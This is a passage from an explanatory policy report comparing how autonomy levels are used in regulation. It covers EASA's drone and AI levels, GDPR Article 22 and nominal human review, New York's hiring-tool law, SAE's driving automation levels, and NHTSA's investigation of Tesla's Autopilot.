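This formula does not include autonomy, but autonomy affects which category a flight can use. Under the 2019 regulation, an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that follows a preset route while a pilot stands ready to take over is only automatic, and can fly in any category. EASA's guidance excludes autonomous drones from the open category because they need more verification than that category's simple product checks provide. They can fly in the specific and certified categories, where the authority can ask for stronger evidence. The operator of an autonomous drone has to show that automatic functions will handle the emergencies a pilot would otherwise handle.

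Most inputs to SORA, such as the drone's wingspan, the population density and the type of airspace, are easier for an outsider to check than a claim about how pilots will behave. The class is also reassessed when the drone's use changes, because a new route needs a new calculation. The method works less well where harm does not depend on location. A regulator cannot use a map to estimate how many people a coding agent could affect, so a similar calculation for agents would have to measure something else, such as their permissions.

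### EASA's levels for AI

AI that learns from data is hard to fit into this system, because its behaviour depends on its training data as well as on what engineers specified. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four broad levels of AI, based on the relationship between the AI and its user. Level 0 covers automated gathering and analysis of information with no link to a decision. The agency's concept papers, which are guidance, not law, divide each of the other three levels in two.

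| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks as the user directs | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when needed | Limited |
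| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None |

The split between information, decision and action resembles the four-stage model of 2000. A Level 1 assistant might warn pilots that the runway ahead is too short and leave them to abandon the landing. A Level 2 system, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, might abandon the landing itself while the pilots watch and can overrule it. A Level 3 system could do so with nobody watching in real time.

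Each level adds duties to those of the levels below it. At Level 1, the developer needs evidence about the training data, the system's performance within its declared conditions, and whether users can understand its output. At Level 2, EASA adds design principles for safe interaction between people and AI. At Level 3, the developer must also account for a user who may be far away or absent. EASA still lists who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation among its questions for regulators.

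EASA generally expects evidence to be in proportion to both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. In the concept papers, severity largely determines how rigorous the evidence about the learning process must be, much as it does for conventional software, while the AI level determines more of the duties about the human's role. A Level 1 system that warns of a collision can therefore need very different evidence from one that suggests a more comfortable altitude. EASA also says an AI tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

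Grading the human's role separately could have helped with MCAS. MCAS was not a learning system, but its division of work with the pilots would have put it at about Level 2, since it acted automatically and they could override it. EASA expects a workable human role to include training, alerts, override and recovery, and it would have been hard to square this with leaving MCAS out of the manual. The levels share one weakness with the severity classes, though. Level 1B gives the user full authority, even if a pilot approves the AI's advice as automatically as the recruiter might. EASA recognises that users may trust AI too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

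### Rulemaking and approvals by late 2026

None of these levels has binding rules of its own yet. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet answered them. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers it for the first time, and took comments until 12 August.

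Regulators have long used severity classes to certify airliners, and they use SORA to approve drone flights. EASA's AI levels have almost no record of use in approvals. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for runway overrun alerts, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both would probably be at Level 1 if they only inform the crew. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among the agency's recent work, but no approved system at any level. One finalist in a competition at the agency's AI event that month was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stressed that the pilot still makes the decision.

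## Laws triggered by fully automated decisions, from 1995

Since 1995, European data protection law has used a much simpler scale of autonomy than EASA's. It separates decisions that a computer makes alone from all others and applies its strictest rules only to the first group. France's 1978 data protection law had already barred companies and public bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile.

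### From the 1995 directive to Article 22

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992 the European Commission had justified the rule by warning that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. But the rule covered only decisions that no person made, not those in which a person deferred to a computer, and courts rarely applied it.

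The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the threshold in its Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, set out three conditions for the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

- There must be a decision about a person.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics.
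- It must have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing housing benefit. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, but a film recommendation would not qualify.

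An organisation can still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. The organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

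### The nominal human reviewer

The word "solely" leaves organisations a way to avoid these rules by involving a person in the decision. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". If a lender's software refuses an application, and an employee with 20 seconds per file and no access to the reasons clicks to confirm, the guidance, read literally, would treat the refusal as a human decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similarly narrow view of the older rule in 2014, holding that a credit score was not an automated decision if it merely gave a person the basis for the final one.

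European data protection authorities wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer meets that standard. When drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud, Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but an appeal court found in 2023 that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

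Even detailed records may not show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose two banks' software each refuses 1,000 applicants, and reviewers at each bank overturn 20 of the refusals. At the first bank, 20 refusals were wrong and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, 200 were wrong and the reviewers picked 20 files to overturn at random, so on average they corrected four mistakes and reversed 16 sound decisions. Both banks would report that reviewers overturned 2% of refusals. A regulator would have to re-examine a sample of files to tell the two banks apart.

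A decision that falls outside Article 22 is still subject to the rest of the GDPR. Reed and colleagues describe a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. The duty to process data fairly therefore applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. But if a human nominally reviews the decision, the applicant loses the protections specific to automated decisions, including the right to a proper human review.

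### The SCHUFA ruling

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

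If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not have given a full one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision where it plays "a determining role" in granting credit. It reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 if scoring counted only as preparation. (The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts some preparatory tasks from its high-risk class.) The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions.

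The ruling rests on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, observed that it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description to settle the question. The judges gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. If one bank refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants and another refuses 60%, the same score may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not to the second, and SCHUFA may not know how often each bank refuses.

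The same reasoning might cover the recruiter's tool if the recruiter almost always interviews the candidates at the top of its list. The CJEU focused on how much the machine's output determined the result rather than on who formally made the decision. That approach is closer to the Commission's concern in 1992.

### Changes since 2023

In February 2025 the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that a company making such an assessment must tell the person which procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

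The United Kingdom has relaxed the prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. This writes into statute the regulators' view that a nominal reviewer is not enough to take a decision outside the rules. But the act also permits most fully automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The main remaining prohibition covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because it can usually automate the decision openly.

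The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the proposed wording, which allows a significant decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing cases. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. A bank with many loan officers could then automate its refusals without showing that full automation was the only way to handle them.

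The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected and asked for clarification to make the changes legally sound. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. A Council draft then appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22, as the digital rights group EDRi noted with approval in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow. Article 22 therefore still had its 2018 wording in December 2026.

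The EU has already moved away from requiring full automation as the trigger for protecting gig workers. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to bring into national law by 2 December 2026, covers systems that support significant decisions about workers as well as systems that make them. It also requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

### New York City's hiring law

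New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, also covers some tools that leave the final choice to a person. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

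The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person. A tool is therefore not covered if its score counts for 45% of the decision and an interview counts for 55%, but it is covered if its score counts for only 30% and four other criteria count for 17.5% each.

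The audit compares how often the tool selects candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers and record what a job applicant would experience. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and only 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is in scope. An employer with no audit may have no tool, a tool it considers exempt, or a tool it is using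 illegally. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with such a tool, staff failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

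The department had relied mainly on complaints, which work poorly for enforcing this law. Candidates learn from the employer's notice that software scored their applications, and an employer that breaks the law may well not have posted a notice.

### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including rules against solely automated decisions and rules that require "meaningful" human input. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, a problem that better enforcement would not solve. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and often make the combined decision less accurate or less fair. The experiments on supervising automation point in a similar direction.

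Green concluded from this that oversight requirements can even do harm, by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that a person always has the last word. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because the score would not determine the sentence. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, but had no evidence that judges could correct for those limits.

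Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system.

Human review does sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where a tool scored the risk to each child and call workers decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information beyond the score, unlike the lender's employee, who has 20 seconds per file.

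Appeals are another reason to keep human review, since abolishing it would remove that remedy too. An applicant who contests a refusal can point out that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer then has a specific claim to check, which is much easier than monitoring mostly correct decisions for a rare mistake.

These replies show that human oversight can be useful, which Green's argument allows. The hotline study is the kind of evidence Green wanted agencies to produce in advance. Green's objection is strongest against rules, such as Article 22, that drop other protections when a human reviewer is present.

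### Where the threshold fails

An all-or-nothing autonomy threshold fails the first test, catching dangerous systems, because a biased ranking of job applicants can do the same damage whether a recruiter approves it without thinking or no one looks at it. Article 22 also does not cover some systems that act alone. A coding agent that deletes a shop's customer records has not made a decision about any of the customers, so the article's protections do not apply.

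It also fails the third test, because an outsider can't easily tell a careful reviewer from a nominal one. New York's researchers could not even tell which employers had a covered tool. The fourth test is whether the class stays correct as things change. A reviewer who reads every file in January may be approving them unread by June, while the company's written procedure and therefore its apparent class stay the same.

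Article 22 does better on the second test, sparing harmless systems, but only because it also requires that a decision seriously affect someone. That condition concerns the decision's consequences, not the system's autonomy. How well a law does on the fifth test depends on the duties it attaches to the threshold. New York's bias audits do better than a duty to add a reviewer.

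## Driving automation levels and how they entered law, from 2014

Article 22 sorts decisions into two groups, while car engineers sort driving automation into six levels. The levels come from J3016, a document first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes industry standards. SAE offers J3016 as a shared vocabulary, which lawmakers can use to define what a rule covers. Several lawmakers have also made a company's duties depend on the level of automation.

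### The driving task

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) starts from the "dynamic driving task", everything someone has to do in real time to drive in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a car can drive itself completely even if its passenger decides where it goes.

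Watching and reacting together are called "object and event detection and response". If a cyclist swerves into the lane, the driver or the automated system has to notice an object, recognise it as a cyclist, prepare to brake and then brake.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. "Fallback" is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. Either a person takes over, or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder, that makes a crash less likely.

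The automation also has to be sustained. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so it counts as Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

### Five questions

SAE International bases the levels on five distinctions, which work as a series of questions:

1. Does the feature control the steering or the speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
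2. Does it control both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the detection and response? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | What the person does while the feature is on | Example |
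|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watches the road and supervises | Combined steering and speed control on a motorway |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Need not supervise, but must take over when asked | Driving in motorway traffic jams |
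| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing | A driverless taxi in one part of a city |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing | A car that can go wherever a typical driver could |

One example is a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams. It steers, controls the speed and responds when another car cuts in, so the answer to the first three questions is yes. When it reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several more seconds. The answer to the fourth question is no, which makes it Level 3. It would still be Level 3 if it could pull over by itself wherever there was a clear hard shoulder, because it would need a person everywhere else and SAE does not allow a "Level 3.5".

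The person at Level 3 has to be "receptive" but does not have to monitor anything. SAE compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. Unlike someone answering a phone, though, the driver may have to steer around a crash a few seconds later. A driver can probably assess the road much faster than Bainbridge's operators could assess their plant, but Level 3 depends on nearly every driver doing it in seconds.

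### A label that the manufacturer assigns

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. This partly answers the airlines' complaint about automation ladders, since a driver who switches features also switches levels. After a crash, investigators therefore have to find out which feature was on.

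The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature stays at Level 3 and the user is still classed as the person ready to take over. A prototype taxi with a test driver who constantly watches the road is Level 4 if the company is designing it to work without a driver.

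Suppose two companies sell identical software that makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres. One company designs its product for a driver who supervises and says so in the manual, which makes it Level 2. The other designs for no supervision and calls its product Level 4. The first product is safer only if its customers watch the road, and nobody can tell whether they do by reading the manual or examining the software. J3016 therefore fails the third test, whether an outsider can verify the class, and SAE more or less says so.

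J3016 is also a taxonomy, not a safety standard. It imposes no requirements, and SAE warns against concluding that a feature is unsafe because it does not meet the definition of Level 4. A higher level does not mean better technology either. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, and a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE says that describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately requires both the level and the operational design domain. Most people quote only the level, which leaves out the speeds, weather and other road users the feature is designed to handle.

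### Revisions up to 2026

According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the original 2014 edition of SAE International's *J3016* gave detailed definitions only for the highest three levels. The 2016 edition clarified how Levels 0 to 2 differ and what the taxonomy covers, but kept the levels' names and numbers. The 2018 edition incorporated lessons from research projects in Europe and the United States.

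SAE wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The new edition kept the six levels but grouped Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support", which, in the view of the Open Road Law Blog, ended the confusion of calling a Level 1 system automated. It also distinguished Levels 3 and 4 more clearly and defined two kinds of remote help. If a driverless taxi stops at unexpected roadworks and a person in a control room gives it a path around them, that is remote assistance, and the taxi remains at Level 4. If the person steers and brakes from the control room, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe this widening of scope over ten years, from technical terms to human roles and then to fleets and remote assistance.

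A newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, dated September 2026, keeps Levels 0 to 5 but replaces short names such as "partial driving automation" with fuller descriptions. Level 2 is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and the description of Level 3 mentions that a person has to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The abstract states that the document "is not a safety standard".

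### US federal policy and crash reports

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, replacing a five-level scale that its road safety agency had published in 2013. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits this adoption with making J3016 the de facto global standard. The policy asked companies working on Levels 3 to 5 to explain how they had dealt with 15 safety topics. The policy was guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

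Binding duties followed in 2021, when NHTSA, the road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems, its term for Levels 3 to 5. The latest version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it still covers crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact.

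| Crash on a public road | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle has to be towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
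| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order defines the levels using the April 2021 edition of J3016, so the September 2026 rewording does not change anyone's duties. Following SAE, the order also counts a prototype as an automated driving system, even with a safety operator on board, if the company intends it to become one.

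NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, kept the order unchanged and explained why reporting duties differ by level. The duties are heavier for Levels 3 to 5 because those systems do all the driving without a driver's involvement. One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2, but the agency replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. Organising the duties around uses such as commercial ride-hailing would have been a step towards application tiers, but the agency declined because it would mean a larger overhaul of the reporting system. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

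Reporting takes fairly little time, an estimated 19,208 hours a year for all the companies together, so placing a system in the wrong class does limited damage. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and automated driving systems as Level 2, and was working with them to correct the data.

The different thresholds also make the two groups hard to compare. Suppose a Level 2 fleet and a Level 4 fleet each have 100 crashes, 10 that send someone to hospital and 90 that only dent a bumper. The Level 2 company reports 10 crashes and the Level 4 company may have to report all 100, even though the fleets are equally safe.

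### California's permits

SAE International advises against the word "autonomous", partly because some automated vehicles depend on communication with outside systems. It notes that some US states have used the word for roughly Level 3 and above. California is one of them. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a company needs a permit to test a vehicle at Levels 3 to 5 on public roads, but not at Level 2. To test without a driver on board, the company must also certify that the system is Level 4 or 5.

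This gives companies a much stronger reason to care about the level than a crash report does. Even before the 2018 rules, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because they needed constant human monitoring. Within days the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars. SAE's approach to prototypes would also have counted against Uber, because the company was developing the cars to work without drivers. A company that says it has no such plan is harder to challenge, because the level depends on what the company intends.

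### UN Regulation 157

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, in June 2020. It applies in Japan, the European Union and other places that have accepted it, but not in the United States. It first allowed the systems only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed lane changes.

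The regulation includes requirements that are not in J3016. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake, such as blinking or moving the head. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds and then brings the car to a stop. SAE would still call a feature Level 3 if it had no such backup and relied entirely on the driver to take over.

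The regulation does well on the fifth test because these duties directly address the obvious hazard at Level 3, a sleeping driver. It uses the level only to define which systems it covers. Most of the safety comes from the limits on roads and speed, the checks on the driver and the automatic stop. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that a first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in general had received formal approval.

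### How car engineers rate hazards

Engineers use a different scheme to decide how carefully to build the parts. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is a standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems. Under it, engineers list what could happen if each function malfunctioned and rate each hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely drivers, or others at risk, are to prevent the harm.

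| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

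The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. If *S* + *E* + *C* is 10, the hazard is level D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Addition works because each step in exposure or controllability changes the probability by very roughly a factor of ten, so adding the ratings resembles multiplying the probabilities.

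The motor that helps a car stay in its lane might malfunction at 100 kilometres an hour and turn the wheel towards oncoming traffic. People could die, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. If the motor is too weak to overpower the driver, nearly everyone can hold the wheel straight, so the controllability is C1 and the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or class B. A motor so strong that many drivers could not hold the wheel would make the controllability C3 and the total 10, or class D.

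The class changes how the manufacturer has to build the system. For class D, the usual target for random hardware failures that could cause the harm is fewer than one per 100 million hours, ten times stricter than for class B. The manufacturer can also limit the motor's strength, which makes the hazard less dangerous and moves it down to class B.

Autonomy affects only the controllability rating. If the same car has no driver, no one can correct the steering, so even the weak motor is rated C3 and the hazard rises from class B to class D. But a driverless shuttle that moves at walking pace around a campus might cause moderate injuries at worst. Its total is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, which puts it in class B with the supervised car that has the weak motor. J3016 puts the shuttle at Level 4 and the car's lane-keeping feature at Level 1 or 2.

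In aviation, a hazard's severity rating can include the crew's expected response, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did. ISO 26262 rates the driver's response separately, so a reviewer can more easily find and challenge the assumption behind it. That assumption can still be wrong. Engineers normally assume that the driver is fit to drive and obeys the law, but research on supervision suggests that people who watch automation for a long time respond worse when it fails. If 99.5% of alert drivers could hold the wheel but only 93% of those who had supervised the car for an hour could, the correct rating would be C2, and the hazard would belong in class C instead of B.

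ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions. If every part of a camera system works as designed but the software does not recognise a white lorry against a bright sky, nothing has malfunctioned. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. They matter a great deal for Level 2 driver support, which SAE defines on the assumption that the system will miss some objects and the driver will see them.

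## How the driving levels failed at Level 2, and what regulators did next

From 2021 to April 2024, the US road safety agency examined whether drivers caught the mistakes of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Many of the drivers who crashed had failed to catch them. Other manufacturers' Level 2 systems did more to keep drivers attentive, so a regulator could not have determined which cars were a concern from their level alone.

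### The Autopilot investigation

The investigation began with Teslas that ran into emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They studied the cars' video and data logs in depth for 446 crashes and relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions for the other 510, though they had video and logs for some of those.

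| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The car's front struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently turned off the steering function by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Too little data, another vehicle at fault, or Autopilot irrelevant or not fully on | 377 | 15 |

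The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the obstacle. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for more than ten in 19 of those. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 100 metres. But in the crashes with data on what the driver did, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked only in the last second. In Virginia in July 2023, for example, a Tesla on a rural highway hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. The crash was fatal, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

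These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. At the time, the checks relied largely on sensing slight pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

The 111 accidental switch-offs happened when drivers tried to adjust the steering. Autopilot resisted, and a firm enough push turned off the steering function but left the cruise control on. This dropped the car from Level 2 to Level 1, possibly without the driver noticing. In 43 of the 55 such cases that investigators studied in depth, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

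### Why the level hid the hazard

Investigators compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and could be used widely, including in conditions Tesla advised against. The rival systems they tested resumed by themselves after a driver adjusted the steering, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved.

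All of these systems are Level 2 because the definition requires the driver to supervise but doesn't require the car to check that they do. How well the car checks can matter as much as how well it drives. Suppose two Level 2 systems each make a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres. Drivers of the first car miss 1 in every 1,000 of these mistakes, while drivers of the second, who look away more often, miss 10. The first car then crashes once every 10 million kilometres and the second once every million.

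Level 2 also covers Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a car short distances in a car park while its owner controls it from a phone. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that the agency ended its inquiry in April 2026 because crashes were few and minor. Aviation's severity classes would have immediately separated a slow car in a car park from one on a motorway.

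The agency concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe, and that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. These findings don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of the crashes that US police record involve an airbag, so Autopilot's crash rate is uncertain. A review of crashes also can't count those that Autopilot prevented.

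Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, citing the recall (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024), and on the same day began to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether their drivers were watching the road. The inquiry into the recall appears to be still open.

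### Full Self-Driving, also at Level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, but Tesla still classes it as Level 2. The agency has been investigating two ways FSD can leave even a driver who is willing to supervise unable to intervene.

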